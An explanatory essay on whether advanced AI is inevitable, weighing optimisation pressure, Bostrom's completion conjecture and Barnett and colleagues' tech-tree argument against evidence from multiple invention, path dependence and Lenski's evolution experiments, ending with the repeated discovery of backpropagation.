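# Is advanced AI inevitable? The argument from optimisation pressure and the case against it

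## What does it mean to say that advanced AI is inevitable?

The claim that advanced AI is inevitable means that machines able to match or surpass people at intellectual work will come to exist whatever anyone decides. "Advanced" has no agreed threshold. At the upper end is the "ultraintelligent machine" that the statistician I. J. Good imagined in 1965, which could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The philosopher David Chalmers begins from Good's definition in *The Singularity*. Writers now more often use the terms artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do the intellectual work people do, and artificial superintelligence (ASI), which would do it far better than any person.

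People also make the claim about more ordinary AI products. *Is AI Dominance Inevitable?* (Eisikovits, 2024) describes AI's promoters telling companies that they will fall behind without it, teachers that their students will be unable to compete for jobs, and defence planners that China and Russia are already investing in it. Eisikovits, a philosopher at the University of Massachusetts Boston, points out that many of these promoters make a living from AI's adoption. Their financial interest is a reason to check their claims, though it does not make them wrong.

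The idea is older than the computer. In *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter published in the New Zealand newspaper *The Press* on 13 June 1863, Samuel Butler compared the simple lever with the machinery of the steamship *Great Eastern* and concluded that machines were advancing much faster than animals and plants. He suggested that human use acts on machines as natural selection acts on living things, so that watches might one day drive clocks to extinction. Machines could not reproduce without human help, but he thought that people might remove this obstacle out of self-interest. He called the supremacy of machines a "question of time" and gave no date. He expected people to live under the machines as horses and dogs live under people, and rather comfortably. He then called for every machine to be destroyed, and added that if people found this impossible, their servitude had already begun.

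### A search over five designs

The modern argument extends Butler's comparison with selection to *optimisation pressure*, which is any process that repeatedly keeps what scores better on some measure and drops what scores worse. Markets do this to products, war to armies, natural selection to organisms, and training to the numerical settings inside an AI model. Such a process can run without anyone being in charge of it or wanting the result. Foresight can speed it up. Allan Dafoe, who studied the history of technology before joining Google DeepMind, gave the example of the wind tunnel in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours. It gives aircraft designers a model of the world in which they can discard bad wings without building and crashing a plane to test each one.

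A toy example shows what such a process can and cannot find. Five designs stand in a row and score 2, 3, 5, 4 and 9. A searcher starts at the first, can try only the designs next to the current one, and moves only if the score goes up. The searcher goes from 2 to 3 to 5, then stops because the neighbours of 5 score 3 and 4.

A *local optimum* is a state that no small change improves, although a better state exists elsewhere. The design that scores 5 is a local optimum, and the design that scores 9 is the best state. A *reachable state* is one that people can get to from the present by steps they are able and willing to take. The design that scores 3 is reachable, and the searcher will finish there if the money runs out after a single step. So the best state, a reachable state and the state actually reached can be three different designs.

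Whether a searcher gets from 5 to 9 depends on what it is "able and willing" to do. One that could jump two places would go straight there. One that could accept a loss would get there too, losing one point by stepping down from 5 to 4 and then gaining five. Natural selection is bad at taking the step down. Fernando Borretti, in *On Inevitability* (2026), calls evolution a "greedy optimizer", one that takes the nearest gain and cannot plan or easily go back.

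The result also depends on where the search starts. Both neighbours of the design that scores 4 score higher, and a searcher who takes whichever one they find first may finish at 9 or get stuck at 5.

Finally, the scores measure whatever the process rewards. Suppose they are profits, and the people who have to live with the designs would rank them in the opposite order. The searcher still makes the same moves and stops at the same design, which is the one those people like second least.

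### The argument in five premises

Stated in full, the argument for inevitability needs five premises:

1. Advanced AI is physically possible.
2. A chain of steps leads to it from the present, and each step pays someone.
3. The search goes on.
4. Nothing blocks every route for good.
5. What the pressure rewards is not human benefit.

The argument's defenders conclude from the first four premises that advanced AI will exist at some point. The fifth premise adds that it may well take a form that does not serve people. If only the fifth is false, the argument that advanced AI will exist is unaffected.

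If advanced AI is physically impossible, no amount of money or rivalry can produce it. Few people in the debate argue that it is impossible. Borretti, for example, thinks the inevitability claim is false but accepts that engineers can probably improve on brains, which evolved without foresight.

Suppose instead that advanced AI is possible, but that no series of steps leads to it in which each step benefits whoever takes it. Advanced AI would then be like the design that scores 9, with a dip in front of it. A government or a rich enthusiast might still accept the losses and get across, but its arrival would depend on that one decision, so it would not be inevitable. The premise requires only that each step benefit whoever takes it. The steps need not benefit society, and different people may take them for different reasons.

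The search might also stop. Prinz (2013), commenting on Chalmers's argument that machines will exceed human intelligence, stresses that it holds only "absent defeaters", such as a natural disaster or a lack of motivation. If either ended research, the world would stay at whatever point on the chain it had reached. A searcher can also miss a path that exists, like the one who starts at 4 and steps the wrong way. The argument must therefore assume many searchers, or searchers who keep starting again from different places, to conclude that someone will follow the chain.

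The conclusion would be false if a law, a treaty or a shared taboo closed every route to advanced AI and never lapsed. If only some routes were closed, the search would continue along the others. A ban that collapsed after thirty years would disprove the claim that AI must come within twenty years, but not the claim that it must come eventually.

Unlike the other premises, the one about human benefit does nothing to show that AI will arrive. If it is false, and the pressure does reward what is good for people, advanced AI still arrives, but people have much less reason to mind. The premise is that human benefit is a by-product of something else the pressure rewards, such as sales or military strength, and may disappear when these can be increased without benefiting people. This does not mean that the pressure rewards harm, and a market often rewards products that their buyers are glad to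 have.

### Eventually, or within a stated number of years

*Eventual inevitability* is the claim that something will happen at some time, with no date attached. This is a weak claim, because almost anything that stays possible at a steady rate becomes nearly certain over a long enough period. If an event has a 1 per cent chance of happening in any year, whatever happened in the years before, the chance that it has happened within *n* years is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. That is about 10 per cent after ten years, 63 per cent after a hundred, and more than 99.99 per cent after a thousand. Borretti gives the example of human extinction, which thermodynamics makes "inevitable" in this sense, though nobody concludes that it ought to happen today.

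That sum assumes that the yearly chance stays constant. If it starts at 1 per cent but halves every year, the total never rises above 2 per cent. A barrier that merely keeps the yearly chance low will eventually fail, but one that grows stronger fast enough may hold for ever, which is why the fourth premise has to say "for good".

*Dated inevitability* is the claim that something will happen within a stated number of years whatever people choose. Borretti calls such an event "n-inevitable", where *n* is the number of years. His example is that AGI is 5-inevitable and ASI 10-inevitable, a claim he goes on to reject. Predicted dates have become much earlier since 2013, when Prinz understood Chalmers to expect human-level AI in a matter of centuries and greater-than-human AI some decades later. Prinz himself judged that far greater intelligence was "likely, but not quite inevitable".

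To say that AGI is inevitable by a certain date is to say that no choice open to anyone would stop it in time. This is easy to confuse with a forecast, which already takes into account what governments and companies will probably do. Someone who gives AGI a 90 per cent chance of arriving by that date can consistently believe that a treaty would stop it and that nobody will sign one. Even a very confident forecast therefore does not establish that AGI is inevitable by then.

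### Having it, using it, and which kind

Showing that someone will one day know how to build an advanced AI does not show that such systems will run companies, armies or governments. In *The Future of Humanity*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) conjectures that people will obtain every important capability that technology could provide, so long as research continues, but he adds that they may not use a capability in a particular way, or at all. The standard historical example is the steam engine, which Hero of Alexandria built in antiquity. It remained an expensive toy until long afterwards, when industry could make engines that delivered power cheaply. An argument that advanced AI will run these institutions must also explain why those who have the capability would use it and why others could not hold back.

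The claim that some advanced AI will exist is also weaker than the claim that this kind of AI will exist. In Borretti's account, the kind available in 2026 emerged as a few companies, with the same small group of researchers moving between them, scaled up the general training of large models, then tuned them to follow instructions, and then turned to reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. Another route might have led, or might still lead, to systems that have different makers and behave differently.

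Bostrom allows that technological history may contain forks, where it could go either way and end in quite different systems. Borretti makes a related objection to people who infer from a rising trend that a particular future is inevitable. He argues that the trends they cite would equally support a future of enhanced humans or of minds copied into computers, and that these futures exclude one another. At most one of them can be inevitable, and the trends give no way to tell which.

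### Technological determinism

Much of the talk of inevitability draws on *technological determinism*, an older family of views on which technology develops largely by its own logic and shapes society more than society shapes it. This definition combines a claim about how technology develops with a claim about its effects, and a person can accept either one without the other.

The economist Robert Heilbroner, in *Do Machines Make History?* (1967), believed that productive technology advances in a single main sequence, so that the steam-mill had to come after the hand-mill and nuclear power after electricity. As evidence, he cited inventions that several people had made at about the same time, the rarity of sudden leaps, and how predictable the general direction of progress had always seemed. He explained the sequence by arguing that people cannot apply knowledge they lack, and that inventors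 cannot turn a machine into an industry until other trades can make the parts. James Watt and Matthew Boulton, for example, had great trouble getting a piston to fit its cylinder. Heilbroner knew of no empirical studies of the question and called his evidence suggestive but well short of proof. He also denied that a fixed order implies a timetable, so his determinism, even if correct, would not support a claim that a technology will arrive by a particular date.

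He was more guarded about the effects of technology. A given technology requires a certain kind of workforce and supervision, and so influences the society that adopts it. But the Soviet Union and the United States used similar machines under different political systems. He thought the computer would surely produce a society with technicians and bureaucrats, but that nobody could say whether that society would be capitalist or communist. He called this position "soft determinism", a phrase he borrowed from William James.

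In its weak form, the doctrine holds that technology limits what a society can do and pushes it in some directions, but people still decide a good deal. Bostrom's view is close to this. He regards technological capability as a key influence on the ground rules of social life, but allows that if history ran again, the Industrial Revolution might happen at another time or not at all.

In the strong form of the claim, technology develops on its own and people adapt to it. Dafoe associates this view with the twentieth-century critics Jacques Ellul, Lewis Mumford and Langdon Winner, who wrote of technology almost as if it were an agent. Later sociologists, known as social constructivists, replied that close study of how the bicycle or the aeroplane took shape shows people with rival ideas making decisions, not technology acting on its own. Dafoe thinks both camps are accurate at their own scale,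 since choices are easier to see close up and patterns over centuries. In his account, competition connects the two, because a new technology "merely opens the door" and military and economic rivalry pushes people to use it.

The argument for inevitability does not need the strong form. If technology moved by itself, there would be no need to defend separately the assumptions that the search will continue and that nothing will block it permanently, since no human decision could end the search or create such a block. On the weak form, both assumptions are factual claims that could turn out true or false.

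Public debate tends to assume the strong form about AI's arrival but not about its consequences. *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026), published in the magazine Technology and Society, examines an October 2025 video lecture in which the American senator Bernie Sanders takes for granted that AI will transform the country. The article calls his starting point "wholly deterministic". That description fits his view of AI's arrival better than his view of its effects, because he goes on to argue that a shorter working week and higher taxes on the rich could prevent the harm he fears.

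Unlike a belief about the sunrise, the belief that advanced AI is inevitable can also affect what happens. The same article describes the letter that Albert Einstein signed in August 1939, warning President Roosevelt that uranium might make a new kind of bomb possible and that Germany had stopped selling the ore. The letter helped start the Manhattan Project, which aimed to build the bomb before Germany did, though Germany never mounted a sustained effort to build one. Borretti sees the same reasoning among AI executives, in that anyone convinced that superintelligence is coming soon regardless has a reason to build it first. If enough of them think this way, work on superintelligence continues partly because they expect it to continue.

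## Will every technology that is possible eventually be built?

If every possible technology were certain to be built eventually, showing that advanced AI is possible would be enough to show that it is inevitable, without any argument about profits, rivals or bans. Bostrom proposed a cautious version of this idea that gives no date. The founders of an AI company have since made a much stronger claim, which also covers the order in which inventions arrive.

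### Bostrom's completion conjecture

Bostrom's version, which he calls the technological completion conjecture, is that if "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease", people will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology".

The conjecture is about capabilities, and different machines may provide the same capability. For example, people have crossed oceans by air in both airships and aeroplanes. The conjecture could still be true if nobody had ever built an airship. So even if it is true, many possible technologies may never exist.

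Bostrom gives two reasons to expect that people will eventually gain the capabilities they neglect at first. Another technology may lead to them indirectly, or general progress in instruments and understanding may make the direct route so easy that it takes only a tiny effort. He compares research to pouring sand into a large but finite box. Where people pour determines where the sand piles up first, but if they keep pouring, it fills the whole box.

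Bostrom denies that the conjecture is a truism, because he counts a technology as possible if it is consistent with physical laws and material constraints, whether or not anyone could manage to develop it. The conjecture could therefore be false in two ways. A technology might be physically possible but too difficult to develop, however long people worked on it. Or people might be able to develop the only technology that gives some important capability but never do so, even though research continues elsewhere.

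In the first case, sand cannot get into a corner of the box. In the second, someone keeps a lid over a corner. A permanent ban on advanced AI would be such a lid. Bostrom conjectures, but does not prove, that no such lid will last. He suggests that a reader who finds the idea broadly plausible might look for exceptions.

The condition could also fail. Bostrom describes a plateau on which a very stable political system, with far greater surveillance powers than any today, chooses to keep things as they are. He thinks that the longer the period considered, the less likely civilisation is to stay within such a narrow range, though he allows that a plateau might be more likely to last than a cycle of collapse and recovery.

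Finally, Bostrom cautions that the conjecture covers obtaining a capability, not using it. Kevin Kelly, who writes about technology, makes a similar distinction on his website The Technium, where he asks whether the picture phone was inevitable. In one sense, an invention is inevitable if someone is bound to make it eventually, which Kelly thinks is trivially true of jetpacks and glow-in-the-dark cats. In the other sense, it must also be widely adopted, and few inventions are. A laboratory that built one superhuman AI and then switched it off for good would satisfy the conjecture.

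### The same technologies in the same order

In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect humanity to develop "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order, in roughly the same way", whatever people choose now. They compare civilisation to a stream running into a valley, which barriers can only delay. They conclude that AI will replace human workers entirely, rather than only assist them as others hope.

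The three founded Mechanize, a company whose business is automating work, and published the essay on its website. They end it by asking readers whether they want to help "accelerate the inevitable" and saying that the company is hiring software engineers.

Barnett and colleagues' claim extends Bostrom's view but also conflicts with it. Bostrom thinks that research priorities can change which capabilities arrive first, and that the long-run results may depend on the order. If Barnett and colleagues are right, that order is already more or less settled.

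They begin from the fact that inventions depend on earlier inventions. For example, nobody could make a telescope before someone had learned to grind lenses. They call these dependencies the "tech tree", a term from strategy games, and argue that people discover the tree rather than design it. The dependencies are hardly in dispute. The magazine Asterisk has published an account of a project that has so far charted more than 1,550 technologies, from stone tools to robotaxis, and over 1,700 connections between them. The chart is a directed acyclic graph, meaning that its arrows run from earlier inventions to later ones and never loop back.

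Such a graph rules out some orders of invention but leaves many others open. If invention C needs both A and B, but A and B do not need each other, people could invent them in the order A, B, C or B, A, C. Ten inventions that do not depend on one another could arrive in any of 3,628,800 orders.

The graph also gives only the earliest date an invention could appear. Hourglasses need blown glass, which craftsmen in the Middle East developed about 2,000 years ago. Yet the earliest evidence of an hourglass is an Italian painting from 1338, more than a thousand years later and a few decades after Europeans had built fully mechanical clocks, which are more complicated.

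So Barnett and colleagues need to do more than show that inventions depend on earlier ones. They argue that inventions follow quickly once their prerequisites exist, citing how often different people make the same invention at about the same time. They also argue that societies with no contact develop the same technologies.

### Inventions made more than once

In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered how to produce aluminium by dissolving its oxide in molten cryolite and passing an electric current through the solution. Aluminium smelters still use the process.

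The telephone was a closer race. On 14 February 1876 Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer filed a patent application, and on the same day Elisha Gray's lawyer filed a caveat, a kind of provisional notice, for a very similar device. Hounshell (1981), in *Two Paths to the Telephone*, records that Gray had sketched his device only three days earlier, about two months after he thought of it. Bell made his comparable sketch on 9 March, 24 days after filing. Gray had told nobody about his idea until he sketched it, because his financial backer opposed his working on the telephone. If Gray had given up the idea as his backer wanted, Bell might now look like a lone inventor.

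Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany developed the jet engine separately in the 1930s, and their engines first ran close together. Barnett and colleagues date von Ohain's first run to March 1937 and Whittle's to April, while Brian Potter, in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025), puts the first runs in 1938 and 1939.

Sociologists have collected such cases for more than a century. Ogburn and Thomas (1922), in *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, listed 148 inventions and discoveries that several people had made independently at about the same time. They concluded that an invention does not depend on any single inventor and is inevitable once its preconditions are in place. In a passage quoted in *Convergence* (Kelly, 2010), they note that at least six men claimed to have applied electricity to the railway independently, and ask rhetorically whether the electric railway was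 inevitable given railways and electric motors.

Kelly takes this to suggest that if history ran again, a very similar sequence of inventions would follow. But Ogburn and Thomas took the railway and the motor as given in their question. Without that assumption, one would have to show that these were inevitable too, along with everything they depended on. If ten inventions must arrive one after another, and each has a 90 per cent chance of arriving in time once the previous one exists, the chance that all ten arrive in time is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. The chance is higher if there are several routes to the last invention, so the argument depends on the number of routes as well as the number of people following each one.

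The sociologist Robert Merton drew the boldest conclusion from multiple discoveries, arguing that they are the normal pattern in science and that discoveries made only once need a special explanation. By Potter's account, he had found just over 260 multiple discoveries by 1961. Merton (1963) observed that scientists, historians, lawyers, Marxists and anti-Marxists had all drawn attention to the phenomenon, so Potter calls the idea itself a multiple discovery.

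One of Merton's examples comes close to an experiment. *Classics in Historiography of Science* recounts that many of Henry Cavendish's discoveries remained unknown after his death, and that other scientists made them again. This is good evidence that the discoveries did not depend on Cavendish. It is much weaker evidence that a different scientific tradition would have made them, because the scientists who repeated them shared Cavendish's tradition and could draw on much of the same earlier work.

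### What the counts leave out

The economist Matt Clancy points out in *How common is independent discovery?* that lists of multiple discoveries prove only that several people can have the same idea. They don't show how common this is, because nobody compiled them from a survey of all ideas.

Clancy gathers studies that try to measure how often people independently make the same discovery or invention. In 1966 Warren Hagstrom asked 1,947 academics whether anyone had ever beaten them to a result. About 63 per cent said this had happened at least once, but only 1.2 per cent said it had already happened on their current project. Assuming that the average project was half finished, Clancy doubles this figure and puts the risk at about 2.5 per cent per project. Hill and Stein found that more than one team had independently worked out 2.9 per cent of the protein structures they studied. Patent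 disputes point to a far lower rate. Between 1998 and 2014 the American patent office decided 1,329 cases in which rival applicants claimed the same invention, which is about 0.02 per cent of the successful applications from a comparable period.

Clancy then estimates how long the world would wait for a discovery if its discoverer gave up. If there is a 3 per cent chance each year that someone else will publish it, the chance that nobody has done so after twenty years is 0.97²⁰, or 54 per cent. At 2 per cent a year, it is 67 per cent. So a typical finding has a less than even chance of being published by someone else within two decades.

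Important ideas attract more people. In Hill and Stein's data, the most popular group of proteins drew almost fifty times as many submissions as the median group. If the yearly chance of a discovery rises to 10 per cent, the chance that twenty years pass without it falls to 12 per cent. Clancy concludes that the main body of scientific and technical knowledge is robust, but that its details could easily have been different. He thinks the discoveries most easily missed are those whose importance people recognise only afterwards, because few people are looking for them.

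Potter's figures for important inventions are much higher. He took about 190 inventions dated 1800 to 1970 from Wikipedia's timeline and looked for rivals to each inventor. In 105 cases, or 55 per cent, someone else had at least described a plausible version or made a serious attempt at one. In 72 cases, or 38 per cent, there were several successes or near-successes. He tried to leave out copies, such as Thomas Hancock's vulcanised rubber, which Hancock apparently began working on after examining a sample of Charles Goodyear's.

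That leaves 85 inventions for which Potter found no independent rival. Some of them probably had one, since failed attempts often leave no record and scientists tend to drop their work when they learn that someone else has published first. The counts therefore likely understate how many people were working on the same inventions.

The record also makes invention look more certain than it is because it leaves out the inventions that nobody ever made. Suppose two prospectors search the same valley separately. Each finds 60 nuggets, including 36 that both find. If all the nuggets are equally easy to find, this overlap suggests that each prospector finds about 60 per cent of them, so the valley holds about 100 and the two have missed 16. But the overlap would be the same if the valley also held 500 nuggets buried too deep for either of them to notice. Multiple discoveries are likewise evidence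 of how thoroughly people search the places where they look, but they reveal very little about what remains undiscovered elsewhere.

Competition also produces some of the near-ties. In *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, Lemley finds some support in the history of major inventions for the theory that inventors work faster because they fear losing a patent race, though he calls the evidence far from uniform. We should expect close finishes when people are racing, and a close finish does not show how long the invention would have taken without the race.

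Better evidence comes from periods when scientists could not easily read one another's work. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, whose study Clancy describes, found that after the First World War began, scientists' citations of papers from the enemy side fell by 85 per cent relative to earlier papers. The titles of papers from the two sides then grew less alike each year until the war ended. If each discovery simply led to the next, the two groups should have kept working on much the same topics.

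The Cold War was a longer test. Andrei Kolmogorov and his students in Moscow developed areas of mathematics in which American mathematicians did comparatively little. After the barriers fell, the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis asked a Soviet colleague about a problem that had defeated him for twenty years, and learned that Soviet mathematicians had worked extensively on such problems. But Clancy notes that it is far from clear that renewed contact transformed the quality of mathematics as a whole. This fits his view that the two sides had developed the same core mathematics and differed in the more specialised areas, although some important results had probably crossed the border during the separation.

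Advanced AI is the kind of technology that several groups often invent independently, because people already expect it to matter and many of them are trying to build it. If one group gave up, another would probably continue. Barnett and colleagues give an example of how quickly invention can follow once there is enough computing power. From the chipmaker Nvidia's revenue, they infer that enough computing power to train a model like OpenAI's GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. The delay was short given the chips and training methods of the time, but they would need a separate argument to show that those chips and methods were inevitable too.

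### Societies that developed apart

Testing whether a different civilisation would invent the same things requires one that developed separately, and Barnett and colleagues use the Aztecs as their example. When Hernán Cortés arrived in Mexico in 1519, the peoples of the Americas had been developing apart from those of Europe for more than 10,000 years. Yet both the Aztecs and the Spanish irrigated and terraced their fields, laid out towns in rectangular grids around plazas, used currency and the concept of zero, and built stone monuments. Both also had a monarch, a hereditary nobility, and officials who collected taxes. So many similarities are unlikely to be a coincidence.

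But this is only one pair of cases. The Spanish had not invented most of these things themselves. Europeans got the numeral zero from India by way of Arabic mathematicians, for example, and the peoples of Europe, Asia and North Africa had been copying one another for millennia. The comparison is therefore between two hemispheres, and there are few others of that size in history. A list of similarities also leaves out whatever one side lacked, such as iron smelting, which the Aztecs did not have.

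Barnett and colleagues list the wheel among the technologies that separate civilisations invented independently. This is true in one sense, because people in Mesoamerica, the region that covers Mexico and much of Central America, put wheels on small figures that Luke Drago describes as children's toys. But they did not use wheels for transport, even though the Maya built raised, paved roads, one of which ran almost perfectly straight for more than sixty miles. Drago emphasises the absence of carts in *Technocalvinism*, his reply to the essay. He co-founded another AI company, Workshop Labs, so he too has a business interest in the question.

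A common explanation is that the region had no suitable animals to pull a cart. Drago replies that people can push carts and wheelbarrows. He adds that the Incas, further south, had llamas to carry goods but never used the wheel.

Carts and wheelbarrows may not have been worth building in those conditions, since a llama can carry a pack along a mountain path that a cart could not use. If so, the absence of carts is compatible with the view that people build what is worth building. But what is worth building then depends on the local animals and terrain, and a technology basic to one hemisphere was not the obvious next step in the other. If a wheelbarrow would have been worth building, then people who knew about the wheel overlooked a useful invention for centuries. Either explanation counts against the claim that societies develop the same technologies in roughly the same order. Neither counts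 against Bostrom's conjecture, which has no deadline, and the Spanish conquest came before anyone could see whether these societies would eventually have built carts.

The Antikythera mechanism poses a different problem for the strong claim. Greek craftsmen built this geared bronze device to track the movements of the sun and moon, and divers recovered it from a shipwreck at the beginning of the twentieth century. Drago calls it a primitive analogue computer, dates it to the second century BC, and says nobody built anything as complex again until at least the fourteenth century AD. The capability eventually returned, as Bostrom would expect, but it was lost for some fifteen centuries first, and modern historians know the Greeks had it only because that one wreck survived.

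Such delays are easy to exaggerate. The Roots of Progress, a blog that collects "ideas behind their time" such as the cotton gin and the bicycle, calls for precision about what existed and when. Hero's steam-driven toy does not show that people in antiquity could have built an industrial steam engine. A fair estimate should count the delay from when all the necessary parts were available and good enough.

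The light-emitting diode is a clearer example because its first inventor built one that worked. According to Asterisk, the Soviet scientist Oleg Losev made it in 1927, but Texas Instruments and General Electric did not reinvent it until 35 years later, in 1962, and Hewlett-Packard produced the first practical displays in 1968.

### Early leads and the QWERTY keyboard

Even if an invention arrives when expected, its form may depend on earlier events. *Path dependence* is the way early choices make some later ones easier and others harder, so that a course of development persists after the reasons for it have gone. David (2000), in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’*, describes it as a property of "contingent, non-reversible dynamical processes". The outcome of such a process depends on particular events along the way, and nobody can simply reverse the process.

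The economist W. Brian Arthur showed how this can happen in a 1989 article, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*. In a version of his model with simple numbers, technologies A and B compete for users who arrive one at a time. Half prefer A and half prefer B, in random order, and each values their favourite at an extra 10 points. Every existing user of a technology adds 1 point to its value, because spare parts and know-how accumulate.

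At first, all the users pick their favourite. The lead passes back and forth by chance, as in coin-tossing, until one technology is 11 users ahead. After that, even people who would have preferred the other one choose the leader. One technology is certain to get that far ahead eventually, and on average it takes 121 users. An observer could predict from the start that one technology would take over the market, but not which. Suppose B would have become far better than A once it had a thousand users. The early users have no reason to take this into account, so A still wins about half the time.

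The standard example is the QWERTY keyboard, which Paul David described in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985). Its layout dates from the 1870s, when neighbouring typebars on early typewriters tended to jam. Typists learned the layout most offices had, and offices bought the machines most typists could use, so QWERTY survived after the jamming had stopped. August Dvorak patented another layout in 1936. David cited US Navy experiments in which typists who retrained on it became so much faster that the gains covered the cost of retraining within ten days.

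The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed this in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990). They found serious flaws in the Navy's experiments and evidence that Dvorak had been involved. They preferred a 1956 study for the US General Services Administration, in which typists needed more than 25 days of practice, at four hours a day, to regain their old speed on the Dvorak keyboard. When these typists and a group using QWERTY then received further training, the QWERTY group improved more. Liebowitz and Margolis argued that if another standard is clearly better, someone can usually profit by helping people switch.

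Their criticism considerably weakens QWERTY as an example of a market stuck with a bad product, but it does less to show that the layout was inevitable. David's definition of path dependence does not require a bad outcome, and typists in France and Germany use different layouts, AZERTY and QWERTZ. Some kind of keyboard may have been very likely once people wanted to write by machine, but the arrangement of its letters was largely an accident.

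### Replaying the tape

Biologists have argued over a similar question for decades. In *Wonderful Life* (1989), Stephen Jay Gould imagined "replaying life's tape", which meant going back to some point in the history of life and letting it run again from there. He thought even a tiny early change would send evolution down a radically different path. Simon Conway Morris, a palaeontologist who had studied many of the same fossils, replied that unrelated species repeatedly evolve similar solutions to similar problems, which is called *convergent evolution*. He expected a replay to produce eyes again, and probably intelligence.

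Barnett and colleagues side with Conway Morris and use the eye as their example. Vertebrates and cephalopods, the group that includes octopuses, separately evolved eyes with a lens, an iris and a retina. Drago answers that humans have two eyes and spiders eight, and that birds fly while people cannot. His examples show that there are many ways to survive, but they do not refute the claim that eyes were likely to evolve. Vertebrate and octopus eyes share a general design but differ in their wiring. Vertebrates have a blind spot because their nerve fibres run in front of the retina and leave through a hole in it, whereas octopus nerve fibres run behind the retina. Vertebrates have kept this flaw, which no small evolutionary step would remove.

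Gould's experiment is impossible for life as a whole, but Richard Lenski ran a small version. In 1988 he started twelve populations of the bacterium *Escherichia coli* from the same strain and kept them in identical conditions. His team froze samples every 500 generations so they could later restart evolution from any of those points. The bacteria fed on a limited supply of glucose. Their flasks also contained citrate, which this species normally cannot use as food when oxygen is present.

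Much of the evolution was repeatable. All twelve populations evolved to grow faster than their ancestor, and their cells became larger. But for more than 30,000 generations, none could feed on the citrate. By generation 31,500, only one population had evolved the ability, and its numbers rose sharply.

Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski then replayed that population's history from the frozen samples in *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation* (2008). They wanted to know whether the ability had required one extremely rare mutation, which could have happened at any time, or whether earlier mutations had made it easier to evolve. They tested 8.4 trillion cells of the original strain and another 9 trillion descended from samples of the first 15,000 generations, and none evolved the ability. Bacteria from later samples were significantly more likely to evolve it.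 The researchers concluded that some change by generation 20,000 had made the population much more likely to evolve the ability to use the new food.

A later experiment complicates this apparently strong support for Gould. Dustin Van Hofwegen, Carolyn Hovde and Scott Minnich (2016) grew ordinary strains of the same species with citrate as the main food and very little else. The ability to eat citrate evolved repeatedly, in 46 independent mutants, and the first key mutations appeared in as few as 12 generations. In Lenski's flasks, by contrast, bacteria could do well by getting better at using glucose, and a mutant that made only slight use of citrate gained little.

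The outcome therefore ranged from an accident to a near certainty, depending on how strongly the conditions favoured it. Clancy's evidence on scientific discovery shows a similar pattern, in which several teams reach a result when researchers expect it to be valuable. The comparison with technology is loose, because inventors, unlike bacteria, have some foresight.

Clancy applies Gould's question to technology in *Are technologies inevitable*. He first argues for strong path dependence. Many inventions combine existing components, and the number of possible combinations grows very quickly. For example, 300 components can form 44,850 pairs and almost 4.5 million groups of three. People explore these combinations haphazardly, and the few ideas that get an early lead tend to attract further effort.

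He then gives reasons to expect limits on how differently technology could have developed. Useful combinations may be a small share of all possible ones, people can discover the same regularities of nature by many routes, and inventors can survey the possibilities far better than evolution does. He concludes that if history were rerun, the timing, sequence and details of technology would probably differ a great deal, but the major kinds would tend to appear eventually. On his view, Bostrom's conjecture is roughly right and Barnett and colleagues are wrong about the order.

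### Whether anything could count against the strong claim

Drago's most serious charge is that nothing could refute what Barnett and colleagues say. His title compares their view to John Calvin's doctrine that God has decided in advance who will be saved. He argues that if a technology arrives centuries late, or has not arrived at all, defenders of the view can say that the critic has not waited long enough. And if people never develop something they could have developed, defenders can say that it cannot have offered a decisive advantage.

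The first complaint is fair against any claim that a technology will exist "eventually", because however long people wait without seeing it, it may still appear later. This includes Bostrom's conjecture, at least while research continues. But he calls it a conjecture and does not infer from it that present choices make no difference to the result. Kelly concedes in *Progression of the Inevitable* that a convincing proof would require running history more than once and getting the same outcome each time. Without that, indirect evidence can make it more or less plausible that a technology will eventually exist, but a failed prediction cannot refute the claim.

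The claim about order is different, because evidence can count against it. It ought to exclude cases like hourglasses that came after mechanical clocks and wheels that never led to carts. Barnett and colleagues can reply that they said only "roughly" the same order, but they do not say how large a departure they would accept. If they would accept a gap of a thousand years, the claim is of little use for planning the coming decades.

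Drago's second complaint concerns a narrower claim later in the essay. The essay accepts that people have held back some technologies, but argues that efforts to prevent one will fail when it offers a quick and overwhelming economic or military advantage. This argument is circular if the only evidence of the advantage is that people went on to build the technology. But the essay gives a separate reason for human cloning, which it calls an apparent counterexample. Cloning would take many decades or even centuries to give anyone a significant competitive advantage, and it has been feasible for only about one generation. People can estimate how long a technology would take to give an advantage without knowing whether anyone will build it.

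So the narrower claim can be tested, if its defenders commit themselves in advance. One could ask experts to rate a set of technologies by the size and speed of their expected advantage, ignoring whether anyone had banned or abandoned them, then check how many of the highest-rated ones people did without, and for how long.

Barnett and colleagues have already said how useful they expect AI to be. They say that it will increase productivity in almost every kind of work, and that any country which refuses it will quickly fall far behind. If the world's governments did refuse AI and kept to that decision, Barnett and colleagues could not explain the refusal by saying that AI had never offered much. They could still say that it had not lasted long enough, because their essay does not state how many years of refusal would count against their view.

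## Did AI have to develop the way it has?

The history of other inventions suggests that the main kinds of technology tend to appear eventually, though their dates and details could have been different. For AI, whether capable systems arrive at all, when they arrive, and what form they take are separate questions. The same evidence can suggest that their arrival is almost certain but that the date depends on luck.

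### Methods that several people found

One reason to think AI would have arrived anyway is that researchers found some of its central methods more than once. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers. Backpropagation works backwards from an error in the network's output to find how much each number contributed to it, so that a computer can correct them all together. Seppo Linnainmaa published the underlying mathematics in Finland in 1970, without neural networks in mind. Paul Werbos developed a version in his 1974 Harvard thesis, and David Parker and Yann LeCun each arrived at one in 1985. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made the method famous in 1986. If any one of them had chosen another career, the field would very probably still have had backpropagation by the end of the 1980s.

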